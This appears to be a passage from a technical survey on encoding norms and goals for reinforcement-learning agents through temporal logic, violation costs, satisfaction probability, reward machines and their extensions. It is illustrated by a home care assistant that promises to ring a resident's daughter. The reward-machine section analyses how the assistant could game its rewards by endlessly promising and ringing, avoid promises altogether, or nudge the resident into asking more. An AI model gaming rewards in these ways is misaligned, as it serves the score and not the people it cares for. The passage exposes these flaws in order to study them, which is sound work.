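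The comparison is slightly uneven because Kasenberg and colleagues don't report running their norm-learning method on the consent norm. They say it could find the norm in principle, but they expect a run to take a long time. They did test the opposite case, with a demonstrator that maximised random rewards on a 4×4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, the norms it found led to nearly as much reward as the demonstrator earned.

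Their consent formula also contains the kind of slip that makes LTL hard to write. It expresses "give care until the person withdraws consent" with the strong "until", which requires that consent is eventually withdrawn. If a resident consents once and never changes her mind, the formula is false however well the robot looks after her. This makes no difference in the simulation, where the signals keep coming, but in a real home the designer would want the weak "until" (W).

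### What a formula leaves out

The labelling function, not the promise formula, determines whether reaching the daughter's voicemail makes c true. Olivieri and colleagues criticize most work for treating this function as a black box, which makes the formulas less interpretable than they look. Their logic allows conditions such as "the object weighs less than 10" inside the formula, where a solver can check them. This works well for measurable quantities, but someone still has to decide whether reaching voicemail counts.

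A formula is also only true or false. G(p → (¬d U c)) is false whether the assistant breaks one promise or ten, and whether the call comes a minute late or never. Two formulas also don't specify which of them matters more.

This becomes serious when norms conflict. Suppose the assistant must also never leave the resident alone while she is unwell. She falls ill at half past four, and the phone is in another room. From then on, no policy can satisfy both norms. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying both therefore ranks all policies equally, at zero, including one that leaves the resident alone and doesn't ring either. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes this problem and a parallel one in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where a conflict can imply that everything is obligatory.

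Software can check in advance whether at least one trace satisfies all the norms in a set. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and NP-complete if the trace has a bounded length. No known method is therefore fast in every case. The check also wouldn't find the conflict here, because the assistant can satisfy both norms on most days. They conflict only because of where the phone is and when she falls ill.

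### Adding violation costs

Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a formula and a positive weight w. At every step, the agent chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step, and the agent incurs a penalty of w, discounted by γ for each step that has passed. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, so policies that cannot satisfy every norm no longer rank equally.

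They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with γ = 0.99 and four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let people get injured (40,000). With the cleaning norm alone, which the robot cannot satisfy all the time, it stopped now and then to recharge. The other three scenarios involved conflicts:

- *A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps.* Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, and vacuuming costs 200. The robot waits.
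- *Broken glass.* At each step there is a one-in-eight chance that the person walks into the room. Leaving the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.
- *Broken glass, when the robot can warn the person.* The person may be on the phone. Warning them costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 on average, and leaving the floor dirty forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

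The last decision depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, a permanently dirty floor contributes 200, which raises the total to about 204, so the robot should vacuum up the glass after all. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

The four scenarios are hand-built, the robot knows all the probabilities, and the researchers chose the weights. They show that the method produces sensible compromises when the probabilities and weights are sensible. Time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms, so ten norms with three-state automata multiply the number of states by up to 59,049.

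When the method is applied to the promise, the agent can excuse a broken promise by skipping only the step at which it made the promise, because it may revise its earlier choices about which steps to suspend. The rest of the day contains no promise, so it satisfies the formula vacuously. Leaving discounting aside, a call one minute late therefore incurs the same penalty, w, as a call that never comes. Kasenberg and colleagues intended the measure to make long violations worse than short ones, and it does so for a dirty floor. To make lateness count, a designer would need another norm, such as G ¬o, where o is true while a promise is overdue. The labelling function would then have to be programmed to keep track of promises, which the automaton was supposed to do.

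The costs also bring back much of what a scalar utility assumes. Every policy has an expected cost, so any two policies are comparable and a preferential gap is impossible. The weights are exchange rates that make one injury as bad as 200 steps of damage to the robot. Because the agent minimises an expected sum, a one-in-eight chance of an injury counts exactly as much as a certain cost one-eighth that of an injury. The formulas and automata still supply the memory, but in the product the cost at each step is an ordinary Markov reward with a minus sign.

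Kasenberg and Scheutz mention lexicographic orders as an alternative for future work. In a lexicographic order, a lower-priority norm counts only when all the higher ones are tied. This removes the exchange rates, but the order still ranks every pair of options. If a designer writes the resident's independence and her safety as two norms, either method will choose between plan I and plan S, even if the resident does not rank them.

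## Training an agent to satisfy a temporal formula

A policy can rarely guarantee that a formula will be satisfied, because chance affects what happens. The standard objective is therefore to maximize the *satisfaction probability*, which is the probability that a trajectory produced by the policy satisfies the formula. To train an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers have to turn this objective into a reward.

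### Rewarding acceptance in the product

This is simple when every trajectory has a last step:

1. Turn the formula into an automaton. For the promise to ring the daughter, the automaton has the states Clear, Outstanding and Broken.
2. Run the automaton in step with the environment. If the environment is in state s and the automaton in state q, the product is in state (s, q). When the environment moves to s′, the automaton reads the propositions L(s′) that the labelling function lists there and moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), where δ is its transition rule.
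3. At the last step, pay a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it doesn't.

If a reward is 1 on trajectories that satisfy the formula and 0 on all others, its average is the probability of satisfying the formula. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove this in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* for finite traces and several agents, each with its own formula. The care assistant's product state at four o'clock depends on whether its promise is outstanding, so the assistant can learn to ring only if it is.

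Discounting can make an agent learn a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, and one policy finishes in 10 steps with probability 0.9, while another takes 50 steps but succeeds with probability 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 0.81 for the first policy and 0.60 for the second, so the agent learns the first.

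Researchers disagree about how much the automaton's size matters. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (*Live LTL Progress Tracking*, 2026) call automaton generation computationally intensive and suggest this helps explain why practical examples are usually simple, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. Adalat and colleagues accept that the worst case is doubly exponential, but say typical objectives are simple enough for existing tools to build their automata in milliseconds. Both may be right, since tasks with large automata seldom appear in experiments.

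### Traces without an end

Some duties have no last step. The assistant might have to keep checking on the resident for as long as it is in service, which is G F v on an infinite trace. An infinite trace has no final state to inspect, so acceptance has to depend on what happens infinitely often. A *Büchi* automaton marks some of its steps as accepting, and accepts a trace if it takes accepting steps infinitely often. A *Rabin* automaton has one or more pairs of sets, each pair made up of a set of good steps and a set of bad steps. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it takes good steps infinitely often and bad steps only finitely often. Early work used Rabin automata because deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as F G v ("from some point on, always v").

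Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived rewards directly from the Rabin pairs. Each pair had its own reward function, positive for the good set and negative for the bad one, and the agent trained on each in turn. They claimed to prove that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, training on at least one pair finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

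Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the claim is false. In their first counterexample, an agent starts in one cell of a two-by-two grid. It must settle permanently in either of the two neighbouring cells and never enter the fourth. At each step it can rest or move to one of the two cells next to it, say with equal probability. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But each Rabin pair rewards settling in only one of the two acceptable cells. An agent trained on either reward moves on whenever it lands in the other cell, and half of those moves end in the forbidden cell, so it succeeds with probability 2/3.

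The other flaw appears even with a single pair and no bad steps. The average reward depends on how often accepting steps occur, but the formula requires only that they keep occurring forever. Suppose one policy always checks on the resident every ten minutes, while another has a 50% chance of checking every minute and a 50% chance of never checking. Their average rewards per minute are 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent learns the second policy, which is half as likely to satisfy the formula.

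Hahn and colleagues' solution uses *limit-deterministic* Büchi automata, which may make a guess early on, such as "from now on, v will always be true", but are deterministic afterward. The agent chooses the guess as if it were an action. After each accepting step, the run ends with probability 1−ζ, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it does. If accepting steps never stop, the agent is certain to earn this reward eventually. If there are only k of them, it earns the reward undeservedly with probability 1−ζᵏ, which is close to zero when ζ is close to 1. For k = 20, this probability is about 0.18 with ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 with ζ = 0.9999.

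They prove that above some threshold for ζ, any policy that is optimal for this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. But the threshold depends on how many temporary accepting steps a policy can collect and on how much better the best policy is than the next best, and an agent in an unknown environment knows neither. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives another scheme, which varies both rewards and discount factors and also converges to an optimal policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) argues that existing methods with such guarantees need too much data and leave it unclear how to choose the key settings in practice.

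### What finite experience can guarantee

Convergence means the agent eventually finds a good policy, but a designer also wants to know how much experience that takes. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the agent must find a policy within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1−δ, after a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

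Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula is true. "Ring within ten steps" is finitary, but "eventually ring" and "never lock the resident in" are not.

A version of their example shows why. The assistant has two phone numbers and must eventually get through to the daughter (F c). Each call to the right number gets through with probability p, and each call to the wrong number makes the phone company cut off the line permanently with the same probability. Otherwise, the assistant gets an engaged tone. An assistant that keeps calling the right number succeeds with probability 1, and one that keeps calling the wrong number never does.

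Until something other than an engaged tone happens, the assistant has no way to tell the numbers apart. The probability that N practice calls all get an engaged tone is (1−p)ᴺ, and after that it can do no better than guess. For one of the two possible arrangements, its probability of failing to learn is therefore at least ½(1−p)ᴺ. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p).

For δ = 0.1, that is at least 16 calls if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions are the same in all three cases, so no bound based on them alone is large enough for every p.

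Very small probabilities matter here because the assistant has unlimited time. With only 480 attempts and p at one in a million, even the right number gets through with probability about 0.0005. Either choice is then nearly optimal, so the assistant doesn't need to know which is right.

Yang and colleagues also tested the algorithms of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their co-authors. In an environment like the one above, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

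The theorem is about the worst environment, so it doesn't show that agents usually fail to learn such formulas. Maximising average reward over an infinite future has the same problem, so it isn't specific to logic. A designer who knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities can restore a guarantee. In a home, however, rare events such as a fall or a failed phone line often matter most, and nobody is likely to know their probabilities in advance.

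### Changing the goal

The other way to get a guarantee is to change what the formula means, most simply by fixing the length of the trace so that "eventually" becomes "by step H". This loses nothing for the promise, which already has a deadline, but it weakens "never lock the resident in", because nothing after step H counts. Finite traces without a length limit don't help, since the assistant with two phone numbers could keep ringing indefinitely.

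*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed *geometric LTL*, in which each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually c" then means that c happens before the operator expires, and "always safe" means safe until it expires. If the probability is 1% per step, later events lose weight as they do under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99, and a call 480 steps from now hardly counts. Prohibitions lose weight in the same way, so an agent loses almost nothing by planning to lock the resident in at step 480.

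*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) puts the discount into the logic itself, so a formula has a numerical value and later events contribute less to it. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities then cause only small errors in that value, which makes PAC learning possible without further assumptions. If all operators share one discount factor, the formula also translates into a reward machine, a finite-state machine that outputs rewards as it reads the propositions. However, timing affects the value even where the designer doesn't care about it. For example, someone who is content with any call before five may not want the assistant to prefer a call at noon to one at four.

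Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) found a general condition that covers many such changes in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories that agree on the first H steps differ in value by at most ε. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is learnable from a bounded number of samples, and that every computable one is learnable with a bounded amount of computation. Discounted return is uniformly continuous because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 688 adds up to less than 0.1. "Eventually c" is not uniformly continuous, because two trajectories can agree for any number of steps and still have values of 0 and 1. An objective with only those two values is uniformly continuous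 exactly when it is finitary.

Yang and colleagues apply the result to geometric LTL, simple reward machines and the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues with its settings held fixed. But they drop the requirement that the bound be polynomial, so it may be finite but far too large to use.

### Scoring the margin

*Signal temporal logic* changes the truth values as well as the treatment of time. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the room temperature is at least 18 degrees", and its operators carry time intervals, such as "within ten minutes". Each formula has a *robustness score*, which is positive if the formula is true, negative if it is false, and further from zero the larger the margin. The rules are:

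- f(x) ≥ 0 has the score f(x);
- "not φ" has minus the score of φ;
- "φ and ψ" has the lower of the two scores;
- "always φ" has the lowest score of φ in the interval;
- "eventually φ" has the highest.

If the room is at 21, 19 and 20 degrees over the day, "always at least 18" scores 1. Suppose the assistant must also come within 2 metres of the resident at some point in the ten minutes after an alarm, and its distances are 9, 5 and 1.5 metres. That requirement scores 0.5, and so does the conjunction of the two. If every time interval in the formula has an upper limit, the score depends on a fixed number of steps.

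An agent can tell from the score whether it is getting closer to success, which it can't do with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. But the policy with the highest expected score may not be the most reliable. A policy that scores 0.1 on every run always satisfies the formula, while one that scores 3 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise has an expected score of 2.5 but fails 10% of the time. Taking the lower of two scores can also mean comparing degrees with metres, so the designer has to choose a scale for each. This is a technicality for room temperature, but for independence and safety it would assume that a common scale exists, which is disputed.

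Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, tested a related idea on finite traces, with propositions that take values from 0 to 1 and the same minimum and maximum rules. In 12 standard environments, they compared agents trained on these graded rewards, on true-or-false rewards, and on each environment's original handwritten reward. They scored the agents on a separate measure of task completion that was not available to the agents. Graded rewards led to higher completion than true-or-false rewards in 11 environments. The largest gap was in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where completion was 95% with graded rewards and 5% with true-or-false ones. Most of the other gaps were only a few points. The handwritten reward did better than the graded one in nine environments, including one from a set of safety tests, where it reached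 61% against 29%.

### Following formulas the agent has not seen

Most of the work above trains one policy for one formula. Recent work trains a single policy to take any formula as an instruction and carry it out without further training. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *JAXOLOTL*, compared six such methods under identical conditions. They trained each method ten times and ran 512 test episodes per formula. The environments were a grid of letters, a simulated robot moving among coloured zones, a robot-arm version of the same task, and a warehouse with objects to handle. The success rates on finite tasks were:

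| Method | Letters | Zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | – |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

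The near-perfect scores in the last row depend on a hand-designed filter that shows the agent only what matters for its current subgoal, and the filter doesn't work in the warehouse. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL also pursue one subgoal at a time, so they can overlook what later subgoals require. In one test, the agent had to choose between two one-way conveyor belts, only one of which led to the final goal. Whenever both belts passed an earlier subgoal, these two methods chose correctly only half the time. Most of the methods that use the whole formula kept high success rates with up to 32 subgoals. A care assistant with the same weakness might take the resident for a walk at half past four and leave the phone at home.

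StructLTL, the strongest method without a filter, did well in the robot-arm environment with up to nine propositions but much worse with more. A realistic list of household norms would probably need many more than nine. In the warehouse, StructLTL had a success rate of 0.96, so it failed one task in 25, which may be tolerable for fetching objects but not for a rule against locking someone in.

For tasks without an end, Jackermeier and colleagues count how many times the agent completes an accepting cycle of the automaton in an episode of fixed length. Some substitute is necessary because no finite test can confirm that accepting steps will go on forever. But this count is higher for faster agents, and Hahn and colleagues showed that speed is irrelevant to whether the formula is true.

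For finite tasks, a designer can at least measure the satisfaction probability of the finished policy. Adalat and colleagues run the trained policies again and calculate confidence intervals. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 independent simulated days are enough to estimate the probability that the assistant keeps its promises to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The estimate doesn't show whether a better policy exists, and its accuracy depends on the simulation and the labelling function. All six methods in the benchmark assume an accurate labelling function with privileged access to the environment's state, which an assistant in a real home would not have.

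## Reward machines

A temporal formula only divides trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A reward machine has the same kind of memory as an automaton, but it can give any reward at any step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines to give agents access to the reward function, which they normally have to discover by trial and error even though a person programmed it and could show it to them.

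### States, transitions and payments

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later tidied up the definition. A *simple reward machine* over a set of propositions has these parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states, one of which is the start state u₀;
- F, a set of terminal states that end the task, which may be empty;
- δ_u, a transition rule that takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and gives the next machine state;
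- δ_r, a payment rule that takes the same two inputs and gives a number, the reward.

After a step (s, a, s′), the labelling function L returns the set of true propositions, σ = L(s, a, s′). A machine in state u then outputs the reward δ_r(u, σ) and moves to state δ_u(u, σ).

In the general version, each machine state has a whole reward function R(s, a, s′) instead of one number per set of propositions. The reward can then depend on details that the propositions don't capture, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. With more states, the reward for the same step can also depend on what happened earlier, but it is still Markov in the product of environment and machine.

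### Two ways to pay for a promise

The machine for the promise has the same three states as the automaton for the formula: Clear (no promise outstanding), Outstanding and Broken. To keep the table short, we assume that the assistant makes no promises after five and never rings in the same step as it makes a promise.

| Machine state | True propositions | Next state | Scheme 1: pay for kept promises | Scheme 2: charge for broken ones |
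|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | p | Outstanding | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | not p | Clear | 0 | 0 |
| Outstanding | c | Clear | 1 | 0 |
| Outstanding | d but not c | Broken | 0 | −1 |
| Outstanding | neither c nor d | Outstanding | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | any | Broken | 0 | 0 |

Under scheme 1, an assistant that promises at nine to ring the daughter and rings her at four earns 1. But the call returns the machine to Clear, so the assistant can promise again. If it repeats this ten times, it earns 10. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is to spend the whole day promising and ringing.

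Under scheme 2, an agent earns 0 whether it keeps every promise or never makes one. If the phone line sometimes fails, the best policy is never to promise, as with the formula.

Combining the schemes doesn't help much. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for a kept promise and a penalty of k for a broken one, and each promise has a 5% chance of being broken. The expected reward per promise is then 0.95 − 0.05k, which is zero at k = 19. The assistant makes as many promises as it can if k is below 19, and none if k is above 19. A designer could add a proposition for the resident's requests and reward only promises she asked for, but the assistant would then gain by getting her to ask more often.

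The machine's memory determines what the reward can depend on, but not whether the reward is the right one. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't generally stop agents from finding unintended ways to earn reward. However, people can inspect the reward in a reward machine. The scheme 1 column shows that the loop from Clear to Outstanding and back gives a reward of 1 each time, and software could search a larger machine for such loops. The same flaw would be harder to find in a reward function that designers treat as a black box.

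### How the machine speeds up learning

*Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps a separate estimate q_u for each machine state u. The care assistant therefore has one set of estimates for when it owes a call and another for when it doesn't.

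After every step, QRM updates all of these estimates, including those for machine states that the machine isn't in. For each u, it looks up what the machine would have paid and which state u′ it would have moved to. It then moves q_u(s, a) towards

δ_r(u, σ) + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′.

Suppose the assistant rings the daughter on a day when it has promised nothing. Under scheme 1 the call earns no reward, and ordinary Q-learning would learn only that. But the reward machine also specifies that the same call would have earned a reward of 1 in the state Outstanding, so the assistant can learn to ring when it owes a call before it has ever made a promise. This is valid only if the environment would have responded the same way in either machine state. If the daughter is more likely to pick up when she expects a call, the environment's state has to record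 whether she expects one.

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues simplified the idea with *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM), which keeps a single estimate that takes the machine state as an extra input. After each real step, CRM adds one made-up experience for each of the other machine states to the agent's training data. When the estimates are stored in a table, CRM and QRM make identical updates. Both then converge to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but this is not guaranteed when a neural network produces the estimates.

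The machine can also be used for *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. Ng and colleagues showed earlier that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever function Φ is, provided that terminal states all have the same value. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate Φ from the machine alone. They imagine an agent that can make any propositions true at will, compute the best return it could get from each machine state, and set Φ to the negative of that return.

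In one example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office for a reward of 1, and the task ends without reward if it breaks a decoration. With γ = 0.9, the best returns are 0.9 before it has the coffee and 1 after. The added reward for each step of waiting is therefore 0.09 without the coffee and 0.1 with it, so the robot earns slightly more added reward while holding the coffee, even before it has ever delivered any.

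The shaped reward also gives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before fetching the coffee. Breaking one is still no better than waiting forever, since a robot that waits receives 0.09 per step, which also totals 0.9 after discounting. But someone who read the shaped rewards as a statement of what the designer values would be misled.

A third method, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), trains one small policy for each transition between the reward machine's states and another policy to choose among them. Each small policy learns to complete its transition as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. For example, the coffee robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a slightly farther one is much closer to the office. HRM may therefore settle on a suboptimal policy.

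### What the experiments found

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning and two hierarchical methods, one of which used the reward machine to discard useless subtasks. All of them had access to the machine state. The tests covered three environments:

- an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail;
- a grid based on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks that involve gathering materials and making objects;
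- a "water world" of moving coloured balls, with ten tasks that involve touching balls in a given order.

In the office environment, QRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks. The hierarchical methods settled on worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal one after 50,000 steps. QRM also did best in the Minecraft-like grid, and a version with neural networks did best in the water world.

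The 2020 experiments added a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, which received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. After training with CRM, the robot completed about nine laps in 1,000 steps, compared with about six after training with HRM. With HRM it ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while with CRM it learned to slow down before turning. A standard method without these techniques was no better than random after 30 million steps.

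CRM did worse when Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the robot a single distant target, with machine states for the points along the way. Imagining the robot in a different machine state rarely produced a reward in this task, so the extra experiences taught it little. HRM reached the target in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable. Reward shaping helped in the grid environments but not in those with continuous states.

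These methods need less experience but often more computation. When agents learned all ten tasks in the Minecraft-like grid, a run took 1.3 minutes on average with Q-learning, 49 minutes with CRM and 62 minutes with HRM. The extra computation is probably worthwhile for a care assistant, since reducing practice on real residents matters far more than saving computer time.

More seriously, all these experiments assume a perfect labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this unrealistic for many real problems and say it is unclear which state the machine should move to when a detector may be wrong. If the care assistant's software fails to recognise "I'll ring her this afternoon" as a promise, the machine stays in Clear all day, and the assistant has no reason to ring.

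### What finitely many states can't track

A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if they leave it in different states. It can track only *regular* patterns, which include sequences, loops and alternatives but not unlimited counting.

Suppose the assistant promises several separate calls in the morning, and in the afternoon it should get a reward exactly when it has made as many calls as it promised. No reward machine can do this for every number of promises, because a reward machine has finitely many states. Take a machine with k states and consider the k + 1 mornings with 0, 1, 2, …, k promises. At least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If these are the mornings with three and five promises, then after three calls the machine gives the reward on both days or on neither, although it should give it only on the day with three promises.

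*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the general form of this task, in which event A happens N times and event B must then happen N times. A finite machine can handle any particular N, but no single finite machine can handle every N.

The limit matters less in practice than it may seem. An assistant that acts once a minute between nine and five can make at most 480 promises, so a machine with enough states could keep count. But somebody has to write all those states, and the agent has to learn about them. Adding up rewards doesn't require counting promises. Scheme 1 can give any total reward with only three states, because each reward depends on one promise at a time.

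### Extensions

Researchers have extended reward machines in several directions:

| Extension | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting reward automata | Counters | Each possible counter value adds states for the agent to learn about |
| Pushdown reward machines | A stack, from which the machine removes the newest item first | Policies that use the whole stack can grow exponentially with the length of the task |
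| Runtime-monitoring reward machines | Stored variables and if–else conditions | There may be infinitely many machine states, so learning may not converge |
| Symbolic reward machines | Conditions on the raw state, with no labelling function | The conditions must fit a chosen logic, and the machine still can't count without limit |
| First-order reward machines | Conditions on objects and sets of objects | They still need a labelling function |

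Counters are the most powerful addition in theory, because a machine with two or more can carry out any computation that a computer can. A stack adds less power. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a maze in which the agent has to find treasure and then leave by retracing its own path. The machine puts each move on the stack as the agent goes in, then removes the moves one by one as the agent leaves, checking each time that the agent makes the opposite move.

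An agent that sees the whole stack has to learn what to do for every path it might have taken. With four directions and up to ten moves, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks. But the next move depends only on the top item, so an agent that sees only that item has to distinguish five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a condition under which an agent with this restricted view can do as well as one that sees the whole stack, although checking the condition requires solving the full problem with a limit on the stack's size.

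In the experiments, an agent that saw only the top item of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares. An agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest, as did a counting agent trained by ordinary Q-learning. A counting agent that also learned from counterfactual experiences never succeeded. But the maze is a bad case for counters, which have to encode the entire path as a number, and the time limit probably cut some of the counting agents' attempts short. In a simpler task, visiting one letter as often as another, the counting agent with counterfactual experiences did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

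Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language, which is designed for checking the behaviour of running software and can store values in variables. In their test, the agent had to read a number N between 1 and 10, visit two letters and then visit a last letter N times. Their agent learned the task for every N. The counting automata failed above 3 only because Donnelly and colleagues had written them for numbers up to 3. The result therefore shows how much work it takes to write a specification, not how well the agents learn. For values that every agent could handle, the counting agent with counterfactual experiences learned fastest.

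In another test, Donnelly and colleagues hid the machine's state from the agent, which then failed to learn the task reliably. This happened even when N was fixed at 1 and the task required no counting.

The other extensions change the machine's inputs instead of its memory capacity. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace propositions with inequalities about the environment's state, such as "the robot's position is between 3 and 5". They report that their agents do as well as those with ordinary reward machines and better than standard baselines. Like the numerical conditions that Olivieri and colleagues allow inside formulas, these inequalities suit measurable quantities better than events such as making a promise.

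First-order reward machines, which Ardon and colleagues proposed in 2025, could express "every medicine has been checked" without a separate proposition for each medicine. They often need fewer states as a result, although Krug and Neider point out that the tests so far used only small environments with discrete states.

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) add clocks to a reward machine's memory, so the machine itself can keep track of a five o'clock deadline. They report that their agents learned faster than agents trained on robustness scores and satisfied long signal temporal logic formulas more often. They also prove that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies its formula with probability 1.

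*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses signal temporal logic to detect events and runs several reward machines in parallel. The total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. One machine could reward the resident's independence and another her safety, but the weights would again fix how much safety is worth a given amount of independence. All of these extensions keep the assumption that each outcome's value is a single number.

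### Goals that people invent

Researchers designed most of the tasks in these experiments. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, instead asked people to invent scored single-player games for a simulated room full of toys and furniture. They translated the games into programs that calculate the score from a record of what the player did. Like reward machines, these programs can express conditions that extend over time, but they can also count and refer to kinds of objects. Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. When those games resembled the human examples in structure, judges could not tell them apart from games that people had made.

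This is some of the best evidence that programs with memory can capture goals that ordinary people think of, not just goals chosen to suit a formalism. But the evidence is about play, and every goal in the collection came with a single number because the instructions asked for games with a score. The study therefore can't show whether people would also put a number on keeping a promise, or on giving up some independence for safety.

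## Writing and learning the specifications

Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent games, then wrote the scoring programs for them. A designer who wants a temporal formula or a reward machine has to write it herself, infer it from behaviour, or have a language model translate it from English.

### Writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, set out to measure how common mistakes about LTL are. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake in explaining LTL and the rest of the audience didn't notice. They first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL. They gave the most revealing questions to 57 students on a later run of the same logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who thought aloud as they worked. The shares of wrong answers were:

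| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing specifications was leaving out "always". Without it, the formula in the promise example would be p → (¬d U c), which applies only to the first step of the day. If the assistant made its promise at noon, the formula would be true whether or not the assistant rang the daughter.

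When reading formulas, about half of the larger student group and nine of the 11 took φ U ψ to be true even if ψ never happens. The consent formula that Kasenberg and colleagues wrote for their caregiving robot is consistent with the same reading. Some people also added extra operators, writing G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the usual definition of "until" it is true whenever the light is off at the first step.

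These error rates probably overstate how often people get LTL wrong, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. They also judged 18 of the 57 students' formulas to be correct on another reasonable reading of the English. But the sentences were short and mostly about coloured lights, and a list of household norms would be harder to translate.

### Checking formulas

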